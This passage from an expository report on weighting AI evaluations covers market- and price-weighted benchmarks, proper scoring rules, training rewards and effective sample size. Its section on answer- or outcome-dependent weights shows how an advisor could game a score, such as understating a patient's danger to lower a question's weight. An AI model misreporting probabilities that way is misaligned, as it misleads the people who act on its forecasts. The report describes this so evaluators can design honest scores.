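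To score an agent, the benchmark replaces the published figure in the formula for S with the agent's forecast. Multiplying the result by β gives the change in share prices that the forecast implies. The economists' consensus implies no surprise, and so no change. If A is the agent's total squared error in predicting share prices and E is the total for the consensus, then

score = (E − A) / (E + A).

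A perfect prediction scores 1, a tie with the consensus scores 0, and very bad predictions approach −1.

Suppose economists expect inflation of 3.0%, the typical surprise is 0.1 percentage points, and an agent forecasts 3.2%. The agent's forecast implies that share prices will fall by about 0.225%. If they fall by 0.15%, the agent is off by 0.075 percentage points and the consensus by 0.15, so the agent scores 0.60 on that announcement. If they rise by 0.15% instead, the agent scores −0.72, even if inflation turns out to be exactly 3.2%. The score therefore depends on how the market reacts as well as on the accuracy of the inflation forecast.

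On announcements from December 2025 to early May 2026, GPT-5 scored +0.004, meaning its squared error was about 0.8% smaller than the consensus's. The confidence interval includes zero, so the result is a tie. The other three AI agents did worse than the consensus. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.029 and Qwen3-80B −0.122. A simple statistical model that used only each indicator's own history scored −0.118.

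Three indicators accounted for 87% of the agents' shortfall. The agents' average score was −0.0437, of which consumer price inflation contributed −0.0228, retail sales −0.0077 and the PCE price index, another measure of inflation, −0.0075. The economists were hard to beat on inflation because their consensus was within 0.1 percentage points of the published consumer price figure in four of the five months. All the agents missed a sudden rise in retail sales, which grew by 1.7% in March 2026. Economists had expected 1.4% and the agents between 0.4% and 0.6%.

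GPT-5 forecast 1.26 million housing starts for January, 15% below the published figure of 1.49 million, but this error hardly affected the result because housing starts have only 1% of the weight. So much of the weight is on a few indicators that the effective number of indicators is 4.7, meaning that the 16 indicators are equivalent to only 4.7 equally weighted ones. A weighted score can therefore rest on much less evidence than an equally weighted score on the same questions.

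### What equal weighting would mean

Weighting questions equally is hard when they have different units. In a sum of squared errors, home sales and payrolls dominate because their numbers are large. Dividing each error by the typical size of the figure removes the units, but then indicators reported as small percentage changes dominate. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* compares each indicator's contribution under these two methods with its weight in the market-based score.

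| Indicator | Share of squared error | Share of relative squared error | Market-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | under 0.01% | 0.12% | 33.0% |
| Manufacturing survey | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 28.2% |
| Retail sales | under 0.01% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Payrolls | 16.0% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Producer prices | under 0.01% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Existing home sales | 45.1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

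Market weights changed the ranking. Qwen3-235B came second with market weights but fourth by relative error. When the researchers removed each system's single worst forecast, it rose to second by relative error too. Its lower rank was therefore largely due to extreme misses and is weak evidence of whether it was better on important indicators.

The market weights were fairly robust. The researchers re-estimated them without the announcements from March to December 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the economy. No system's score changed by more than 0.025, and only the bottom two systems swapped ranks.

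Market impact is only a rough guide to consequences, even when it is estimated precisely. The unemployment rate has 0.57% of the weight, but a government that underestimates unemployment may set aside too little money for benefits. Good economic news can also raise both expected profits and interest rates, which push share prices in opposite directions, so a small net movement can hide two large effects. The weights make sense for someone who trades the whole stock market around announcements, but a builder deciding how many houses to start would need different ones.

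### Prices of jobs

The price of a job is the easiest weight to understand. In 2025, OpenAI introduced SWE-Lancer, which scored language models by how much they would have earned as freelance programmers:

earnings = sum of the prices of all jobs completed correctly.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) describes SWE-Lancer as a set of more than 1,400 real freelance jobs from Upwork. Prices ranged from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a complex feature, and totaled $1 million. Some tasks were managerial and required the model to choose between proposals. The best model at the time completed 26% of the programming jobs and 45% of the managerial ones, and earned about $400,000.

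Noever and McKee built a simpler version with 1,115 tasks based on job adverts, and used a statistical model to predict each task's price from the skills listed in the advert. Claude 3.5 Haiku came first, with reported earnings of $1.52 million. But 1,115 tasks at the reported average price of $306 would be worth only about $341,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Predicted prices are also weak evidence of importance, since two adverts that list the same skills get the same prediction even if one job matters much more than the other.

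*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer test of whether weighting matters, because it scores the same work in several ways. Its 100 office tasks include reformatting a report and calculating payments in a spreadsheet. A program checks the finished file against a detailed list of requirements and gives each task a score between 0 and 1. A file that the user can't open or edit scores 0.

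The researchers measured each task's labour time by having at least two people complete it without AI. If the slower person took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third person also completed it. The labour time was the average of the two shortest times. For about 20% of the tasks, the people who proposed them knew what similar work had cost. For the rest, three experts estimated a price from the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay, and the researchers discarded an estimate if it was far from the other two. The average task took 2.32 hours and had a price of $6.86.

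If s is a system's score on a task, H is the labour time and P is the price, the three totals are

overall score = sum of s

time-weighted score = sum of H × s

price-weighted score = sum of P × s.

The last two are in hours and dollars, so dividing them by the totals for all 100 tasks makes them easier to compare. The table shows the percentage of the available credit each system earned.

| System | Equal weights | Weighted by labour time | Weighted by price |
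|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 has the best average among the AI systems when tasks are weighted equally, but Qwen3.7-Plus scores highest when they are weighted by either time or money. With time weights, GLM-5.2 drops to fourth and MiniMax M3 rises from last to third. Both the AI systems and the people score lower with either set of weights because they generally did worse on the longer and more expensive tasks. An equally weighted average would therefore overstate how much of the work, measured in hours or money, these systems can take over.

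The change in first place could still be due to luck, because a slightly different set of 100 tasks could have produced another winner. GLM-5.2 leads by 0.40 points with equal weights, which is less than the credit for one perfectly completed task. Qwen3.7-Plus leads by $12.99 with price weights and by 4.6 hours with time weights, each about the value of two average tasks.

### Why a price is not a stake

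A price mostly reflects how long the work takes and what people earn for it. The prices in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, recorded in Chinese yuan, come to about $2.95 per hour of work. The same work would cost far more in a high-wage country, but a mistake in it might do no more damage there.

The price of a task can differ greatly from the damage an error would cause. If a company pays someone $7 to update a payroll spreadsheet, and an error in one formula underpays 200 employees by $100 each, the stake is at least $20,000. The stake can also be much smaller than the price, as with the choice of site for the $200 million factory.

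Scores based on earnings also fail to distinguish a missing answer from a harmful one. In SWE-Lancer, a program that fails the tests earns nothing, whether it does nothing or would delete the customer's data. Zhou and colleagues subtract points for damage to a file, based on how hard it would be to repair, but a task's score can't fall below zero. An agent that ruins a file therefore gets the same score as one that never starts. NOHARM avoids this problem by counting harmful recommendations separately from omissions.

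Prices are still the right weights for some purposes. A manager who wants to know how much paid work an AI system could take over should count a $500 job more heavily than a $5 one. The manager would need different weights to decide which jobs are safe to hand over to the system without checking its work.

### When the weights change the ranking

When two systems have close scores, a small change in the weights can reverse their order. In the office benchmark, Qwen3.7-Plus overtakes GLM-5.2 once the price-weighted score makes up about 17% of the final score, with the equal average making up the rest.

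Six of the ten pairs among the five AI systems have the same order whether the weights are equal, based on time or based on price. For example, Qwen3.7-Plus is always ahead of Kimi K2.6, and both are ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3.

The way an evaluation measures errors can matter more than the weights. LiveMacroEval's second score measures only whether the agent predicted the direction of share price movements, and gives larger movements more weight. Qwen3-235B came second on the main score but last on this one, while Qwen3-80B rose from last to second. Qwen3-235B had often predicted the wrong direction, but had limited its squared errors by staying close to the consensus.

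A later test separates the effect of the weights from the effect of what the score measures. In July and August 2026, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* compared GPT-5, a statistical model and three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5: one working alone, one with extra financial tools, and a team of agents that checked its own forecasts. By average relative error, which ignores market impact, the team came first and GPT-5 second. Weighting the surprises by their market impact left the order of all five systems unchanged, but GPT-5 fell to fourth when the forecasts were scored against the actual movement in share prices. Both scores used the same market weights, so the fall came from changing what the forecasts had to predict. The test lasted only about a month, so the order is uncertain.

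An evaluator can show how much the weights affect the ranking by publishing it under several plausible sets of weights, including equal weights. NOHARM's comparison of neighbouring weights can reveal a fragile ranking, but a hospital can't use it to work out how the systems would rank if it considered a severe error 100 times as bad as a mild one. For that, the hospital would need each system's errors on each case. Zhou and colleagues have released their tasks, grading programs, labour times and prices, so a company that cares most about payroll mistakes can run the systems itself and replace the prices with its own estimates of what each mistake would cost.

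## Scoring rules that keep weighted answers honest

An advisor may know, or learn in training, how much weight each of its answers will carry. Whether this gives it a reason to state a probability it does not believe depends on what determines the weights.

### Weights fixed in advance

If an advisor believes that an event has probability q and states p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). With a consequence weight w, this becomes

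w(p − q)² + wq(1 − q).

The advisor controls only p, and for any positive w the expression is lowest when p = q. The same argument works for every proper score, because honesty gives the lowest expected score and multiplying all the expected scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is lowest. A stake-weighted average divides by the total weight, which is also fixed, so the advisor does best by being honest on every question, whether its weight is 1 or 1,000.

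The proof requires that the weight w not depend on the advisor's answer. Suppose a hospital gives a question a weight of 10 if the advisor puts the danger to the patient at 5% or more, and a weight of 1 otherwise. An advisor that believes the danger is 8% can report 4% instead. Its expected Brier score on the question worsens only from 0.0736 to 0.0752, and the question counts a tenth as much. If the advisor usually scores better than that, understating the danger improves its weighted average.

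The weight must also be unrelated to the outcome. Let a be the weight if the event occurs and b the weight if it does not. The expected weighted score is then

aq(1 − p)² + b(1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

If the true probability is 10% and the weights are 10 and 1, the best report is 1/1.9, or 53%. Reporting 53% lowers the expected weighted score from 0.819 to 0.474. The advisor multiplies its honest odds by a/b, so 1 to 9 becomes 10 to 9. The total weight now also depends on events, but not on the advisor's reports, so in a long record this barely changes the calculation.

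Replacing the Brier score with another proper score doesn't help. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for any proper score, the best report is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The harm this does depends on the ratio of the weights. If the weights were the importance ratings that Lea and colleagues collected for hospital incidents (4.73 when the patient died, 4.09 when there was little or no harm), an advisor that believed the risk of death was 10% would do best to state about 11.4%. Weights based on actual losses do far more harm. In the flood example, a missed flood costs the town $49 million and a needless evacuation costs $1 million, so the weights might be set at 49 and 1. An advisor that believed the risk of a flood was 5% would then do best to state 72%.

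### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Someone who looks only at disasters that happened gives every other case a weight of zero (b = 0). The advisor's best report is then 100%, whatever it believes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. People judge forecasters after catastrophes, and forecasters judged that way do best if they always predict catastrophe.

Forecasters can face serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, in a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. By contrast, commentators credited economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis with superior foresight, often without checking their other predictions.

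Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect with 10,000 random outcomes that were partly predictable and had a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" knew it too, but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The reversal depends on outcomes being hard to predict. When the researchers made the predictable part large enough, the perfect forecaster had the lower error on the largest outcomes as well.

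The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could drift over time predicted both better than a simpler model with fixed parameters. But when the researchers kept only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, the simpler model scored better. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

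Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safe for some purposes, such as checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which an advisor said 30%. It is risky when advisors compete. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether an expensive system, B, predicts heavy rain better than a cheap automatic one, A. B sees A's forecast before making its own. Each system gives a single figure for the hour's rainfall, and the agency scores them by squared error.

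| Hours the agency scores | How a system can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the average it would expect if it knew that at least 20 mm would fall |
| Either forecast was at least 20 mm | B says 20 mm whenever it expects that figure to beat A's forecast, which brings the hour into the contest |
| Either forecast or the actual rainfall was at least 20 mm | B does the same, and otherwise raises low forecasts to 19.9 mm in case heavy rain falls |
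| A's forecast was at least 20 mm | A keeps all its forecasts below 20 mm, so the contest never takes place |

A list of disasters that an AI advisor failed to predict has the same defect unless it also includes the cases where the advisor gave similar odds and nothing happened. A stakes-matched record avoids this if it selects questions by what was at stake when someone asked them and keeps the ones that ended well.

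### Putting the stakes into the decision cutoff

The two possible errors on the flood question still do different amounts of harm, and a single weight can't express both amounts. The solution is to build them into the score through the probability at which the user would act.

Let c be that cutoff and W the sum of the two error costs. A missed event costs (1 − c)W and a false alarm costs cW. For the town, W is $50 million and c is 2%, so a missed event costs $49 million and a false alarm costs $1 million. These losses form a proper score. If the town acts on the advisor's honest belief, it takes the action that the advisor expects to cost less, so no other report can lower the advisor's expected loss. An average of such losses over many cutoffs is therefore also proper.

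M. J. Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that the reverse also holds. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is an average of losses over cutoffs. If m(c) is the weight on cutoff c, the score is

∫ (1 − c) m(c) dc, from p to 1, if the event occurs

∫ c m(c) dc, from 0 to p, if it does not.

If m(c) = 2 everywhere, these equal (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Its m(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. The spherical score, which is less common, gives the most weight to cutoffs near 50%.

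Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets m(c) as the chance that the user will face a decision with cutoff c, multiplied by the expected stakes of that decision. He notes that the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of his house burning down in the next year affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would not change anything he does. For rain, his decisions about umbrellas and picnics depend on probabilities near 50%. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, so it does not account for which probabilities matter to the user's decisions.

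Suppose the true flood risk is 5%. An advisor that reports 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse than one that reports 5%, but the 1% report leads the town to stay, which raises its expected loss from $1 million to $2.5 million. An advisor that reports 50% has a much worse Brier score but does not raise the expected loss, because the town correctly leaves.

| Stated risk (true risk 5%) | Increase in expected Brier score | Increase in expected loss, cutoff of 2% | Increase in expected loss, cutoff uncertain |
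|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | $1.5 million | $694,000 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | none | $84,000 |
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 50% | 0.2025 | none | $77,000 |

A score with a single cutoff is only weakly proper. An advisor that believes 5% loses nothing by saying 3% or 99%, so it has no reason to be precise, and its answers may mislead a neighbouring town with a different cutoff. Spreading the weight over a range of cutoffs fixes this. The last column assumes the town knows only that evacuating will cost $1 million on average and probably less than $1.5 million. The advisor then gets its best expected score only by answering honestly, and the penalty for saying 1% is still about nine times the penalty for saying 50%.

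The weights in that column come from the beta family of scores, which Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, recommend for tailoring a score to its user. The weight on cutoff c is proportional to

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

The average cutoff is α/(α + β), and larger α and β concentrate the weight around it. The table uses α = 1 and β = 49, for an average of 2%. If α and β are too large, the score behaves almost like one with a single cutoff. Merkle and Steyvers note that with α = 30 and β = 90, someone who always says 85% scores practically the same as someone who always says 50%.

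The choice of score can greatly affect rankings. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events. The rankings by Brier and logarithmic score correlated at only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. One forecaster came third by the Brier score and last by the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Another came sixth by the Brier score but first by a beta score that emphasised high cutoffs. The sample is small, so the size of these changes may not be typical.

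One curve over the probability scale can combine cutoff weights and consequence weights. The location of the weight reflects where the user decides, and the total weight reflects how much depends on the decision. A question with ten times the stakes gets the same curve, ten times as high. The curve has to be the same for every advisor. This rules out AUC, a popular measure equal to the chance that an advisor gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that did not. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUC also averages performance over cutoffs, but weights each cutoff by how often the model's own scores fall around it, so the weights change with the model.

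A user who insists on weighting by outcome can still keep the answers honest by transforming each forecast before scoring it, as *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) proves. In the earlier example with weights of 10 and 1, the evaluator would turn a stated 10% into 53% and then apply the weighted Brier score. The advisor gains nothing by making the same adjustment itself. The resulting score is another average over cutoffs, with the weight on each cutoff c proportional to 1/(1 + 9c)³, which puts 73% of the weight on cutoffs below 10%. The method fails if non-events have a weight of zero, because every forecast then becomes 100% and every advisor gets a perfect score.

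### Rainfall, losses and other quantities

Many consequential questions are about amounts, such as how many millimetres of rain will fall or how much money a fund will lose. An advisor can answer with a probability for every possible amount. The usual score for such an answer is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the sum, over all levels z, of the Brier score for whether the amount will be z or less.

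The threshold-weighted version multiplies each of those Brier scores by a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) (F(z) − I(z))² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the amount will be z or less, and I(z) is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. The evaluator chooses the weight for each level beforehand, so it doesn't depend on how much rain falls and the score stays proper. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, show that if w is 1 above 20 mm and 0 below, the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after every forecast amount and observation below 20 mm is raised to 20 mm. Whether 2 mm or 12 mm falls then makes no difference to the score, but it still penalizes false alarms.

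In a hypothetical place where 40 mm of rain falls on one day in ten and less than 20 mm on the rest, an honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of 40 mm every day, while an alarmist is always certain of 40 mm. On the wet days alone, the alarmist scores a perfect 0 and the honest forecaster scores 16.2. Over all days, the threshold-weighted score averages 18 for the alarmist and 1.8 for the honest forecaster. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the same kind of score restored the perfect forecaster's lead over the extremist, with 0.018 against 0.575.

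Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this for forecasts that give a single figure. Taggart later found one, which divides the squared error into a part for amounts below a threshold and a part for amounts above it. Suppose the threshold is 20 mm, a system forecasts 30 mm, and 10 mm falls. The squared error is 400, of which 300 belongs to the part above the threshold and 100 to the part below. A forecaster asked for the average amount it expects does best on either part by reporting that amount honestly. Each part can also be read as the average loss to users whose decision thresholds lie in that range.

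A single threshold can miss disasters. Several days of moderate rain can cause a flood even though no single day is extreme. Allen and colleagues therefore extended the method to combinations of amounts.

### Do weighted scores detect more?

A proper weighted score may still be a poor way to tell which of two advisors is better. Lerch and colleagues argue that weighting usually gains little. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to everything that happened, which is what the unweighted logarithmic score does. In the researchers' simulations, tests based on weighted scores were no better overall, even in a set-up designed to favour them.

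They also found that when nothing in the record exceeds an extreme threshold, the forecaster who gave extreme events the lowest probability scores best, even if that probability was far too low. An evaluator who scores advisors only on their forecasts of catastrophe, over years in which none occurs, will tend to favour the most complacent one.

Holzmann and Klar reply that this analysis doesn't address the question many users have. Someone who cares only about large losses has no reason to penalize a forecaster for errors about gains. Holzmann and Klar simulated two equally wrong forecasts, one wrong about unusually low outcomes and the other about unusually high ones. Unweighted scores could not distinguish them, which is correct for a user who cares about both. For a user who cares only about high outcomes, the first forecast was clearly better, and weighted scores identified it more often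 than unweighted scores did.

They then tested models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns between 2009 and 2016. Two of the models differed only in whether they treated gains and losses symmetrically. On all days together, the logarithmic score showed no significant difference between them (t = −0.39, where values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level). For losses of more than 1%, the asymmetric model was better (t = 2.38). For gains, the symmetric model was ahead, but not quite significantly (t = −1.93). The figures for losses and gains use the censored likelihood score, which uses the forecast's details inside the range of interest and only the total probability outside it. Holzmann and Klar prove that this score gives the most powerful test of its kind. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave only t = 1.38 for the same losses, so the result also depends on which weighted score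 is used.

Allen (2023) takes a middle position in *Weighted scoringRules*, arguing that weighted scores may be worse at detecting that two forecasts differ, but that the differences they do detect are easier to interpret. The disagreement is mostly about whether performance on ordinary cases predicts performance on extreme ones. If an advisor that misjudges small losses also tends to misjudge large ones, ignoring the small losses wastes evidence, but if the two skills are separate, including them can hide the difference the user is looking for.

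### Training a model with a score

A score used to evaluate a finished advisor only needs to favour the right answer. When developers use the score as a reward in training, it also determines how quickly the model improves and on which questions.

Many developers reward a language model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward isn't a proper score, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) states that it can be expected to make a model overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that it encourages guessing, since a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance. To counter this, developers can have the model state its confidence and then add a proper score for that number to the reward. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding a Brier score has improved accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities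 match how often the events happen.

In theory, any strictly proper score should lead a model to the same honest probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different score as the reward for each copy, and tested them on 965 other questions. Each copy made eight forecasts per training question. Training then made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

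The table gives the results, with the beta scores' α and β in brackets. Lower is better in every column.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Beta (2, 8) score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.1067 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.0993 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.0996 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.1017 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.1003 |
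| Beta (8, 8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.1093 |

Every reward improved the model's Brier score and calibration, though by different amounts, and the beta (8, 8) reward slightly worsened its beta (2, 8) score. Schervish's formula suggests a reason. If a model states p and the true probability is q, the slope of its expected score is m(p)(p − q), so the pressure to correct an error depends on m(p), the weight at the model's current answer. The beta (8, 8) score has nearly all its weight around 50%, so for an error of the same size, the slope is about 110,000 times smaller at 5% than at 50%. Training on this score would give a model almost no incentive to get small risks right, which may help explain the model's poor calibration.

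The beta (2, 8) score emphasises low probabilities, as a score for rare disasters would. The model trained on it came third on that score, behind the models trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores. It came first when the researchers took one answer per question, and third again when they took the median of five. Training on a tailored score therefore doesn't guarantee the best result on it. A developer could reasonably train with a general score and use the tailored one to choose between the finished models.

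These differences are small, and most come from a single training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs three times each, the logarithmic reward gave the slightly better average Brier score, reversing the order in the table. The two rewards differed more consistently in the kind of error they produced. Models trained on the Brier score extracted more information from the evidence, while those trained on the logarithmic score varied less at random. A user with a single consequential question can reduce random variation by asking several times and combining the answers, but this can't supply missing information. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the logarithmic-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

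A common version of this training method cancels out consequence weights because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. A weight of 100 makes both the rewards and their standard deviation 100 times as large. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts the model happens to produce. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it trades accuracy against similarity to that model.

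Outcome-dependent weights are more dangerous in training than in judging, because a model can learn to exploit them without understanding them. Developers often give rare events extra weight so that models don't ignore them. With a tenfold weight, training pushes a model whose honest answer would be 10% towards answering 53%, and someone has to convert its answers back before anyone acts on them.

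A scoring rule can also fail to reward accuracy about very small risks. For numerical stability, Turtel and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating the reward. This hardly matters for the news questions, more than a quarter of which resolved as yes. But a model trained with such a limit has no incentive to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, and for a dam above a city, that difference could determine whether repairs are worth paying for.

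## How much evidence a stake-weighted record holds

An honest score can still rest on very little evidence, because a few questions may have most of the weight.

### Effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the precision that unequal weights cost. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted questions that would give as precise an average as the weighted set:

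effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … )² / (w₁² + w₂² + … ).

If the scores vary independently and each has variance σ², the stake-weighted score has variance σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)². An equally weighted average of n questions has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives Kish's formula.

In the example of 990 minor questions with a weight of 1 and 10 major ones with a weight of 100, the weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990. The effective sample size is 1,990² / 100,990, or about 39. Raising the weight of the major questions further brings the effective sample size closer to 10, which is what it would be without the minor questions.

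| Weight of a major question | Share of total weight on the ten major questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 100 | 50% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 12 |

The largest question's share of the total weight gives a quick upper limit on any record's effective sample size. If that share is f, the limit is 1/f², so a record with half its weight on one question has an effective sample size of at most four. The electricity company's five questions, weighted by money, have an effective sample size of 1.02 because the dam carries almost all the weight. With logarithmic weights, it is 4.4. LiveMacroEval's 4.7 effective indicators are the same kind of figure.

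Kish's formula assumes that the scores are independent and equally variable, and that the weights are unrelated to the scores. The scores often aren't equally variable when major questions are harder. The first advisor in the example got every minor question right and half of the major ones, so all the variation in its record comes from its ten answers to major questions. The standard error of its 74.9% score is about 7.9 percentage points, compared with 6.9 if calculated from the effective sample size of 39.

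The first advisor got five of ten major questions right, which is compatible with a true accuracy on such questions anywhere from 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. Even if we treat its accuracy on minor questions as known exactly, its stake-weighted score could be anywhere from 59% to 91%. The second advisor got nine major questions right and came out ahead once the weights were applied. But the reversal that made weighting look so useful might be luck, because the difference between nine and five right answers out of ten has a p-value of 0.14 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

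### What a flawless record proves

Suppose an advisor has made no mistakes on major questions. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Questions, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
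| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an advisor gives n answers without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is close to 3/n when n is large. Ten good recommendations on large contracts are compatible with an error rate of one in four, and 990 good answers about office supplies don't change that unless accuracy on small questions predicts accuracy on large ones. Partial pooling, which estimates performance in one stake band partly from the others, relies on such a link. To show an error rate below 5%, an advisor needs 59 answers if all are right and 93 if one is wrong.

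How low the bound has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 each time it skips a review of the advisor's recommendation, and loses $5 million each time the review would have caught a mistake. Skipping reviews saves money overall only if the error rate is below 1%, so the firm would want about 299 flawless recommendations on comparable contracts, which is more contracts than most firms sign.

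The bound is best suited to recommendations and yes-or-no answers. For probabilities, an evaluator needs either to use an average score or to define what counts as an error, such as a forecast that led to the worse action.

It also assumes that the person or program checking the answers catches every mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below some limit. In the simplest case, where the judge misses one error in five and raises no false alarms, 59 passing answers show that the error rate is below 6.2%, instead of below 5%.

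The bound also differs from the probability that the advisor is safe, which depends on what the user believed beforehand. For example, an advisor might be either good, with an error rate of 1% on major questions, or bad, with an error rate of 20%. After ten right answers, a user who had thought the two equally likely should put the chance that it is bad at 11%, while one who had started at 90% should still put it at 52%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a mailing list on system safety, makes the same point about self-driving cars. Confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the car's design had justified beforehand, and strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

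### Questions that share a cause

Major questions often come in groups. One war may produce questions about oil prices, shipping routes, refugees and a ceasefire, and an advisor that misjudges the war may get all of them wrong. Similarly, an advisor that misjudges a recession may be wrong about unemployment, defaults and house prices.

If each group contains m questions and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

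n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Thirty questions about three wars, ten for each, are worth about 16 independent questions if the correlation between results within a war is 0.1, and about five if it is 0.5. If the advisor's answers about a war were always all right or all wrong, the 30 questions would be worth only three. The upper bound on its error rate after a flawless record would then be 63%, instead of the 9.5% for 30 independent questions.

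How much evidence a record holds depends on the correlation between the advisor's scores. Two events can happen together without making the record less informative if the advisor's errors on them are unrelated. But an evaluator can't estimate the correlation between scores well from a record of three wars, so it is prudent to publish the number of wars as well as the number of questions.

AI evaluations often ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers standard errors that account for groups, because treating repeated samples as independent understates the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, equivalent to overstating the sample size by a factor of about three to six.

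### Telling two advisors apart

Someone choosing between two advisors needs to know whether the gap in their scores is real. The best way is to give both the same questions and subtract one Brier score from the other on each. If the average difference is d and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, n is about 196 questions. A difference of 0.02 is realistic because Bastani and colleagues found that gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5. Halving the difference to 0.01 would raise n to about 785.

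These figures depend on pairing, meaning that both advisors answer the same questions. Suppose each advisor's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.875, which gives the 0.1 used above. If the advisors answered different questions, each would need about 1,570 of them, because differences in question difficulty would no longer cancel out. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for paired comparison of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Wang with showing that pairing can be several times more powerful, and with separating the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in the models' answers. An evaluator can reduce the noise in the answers by asking each question several times, but needs more questions to reduce the noise from question choice.

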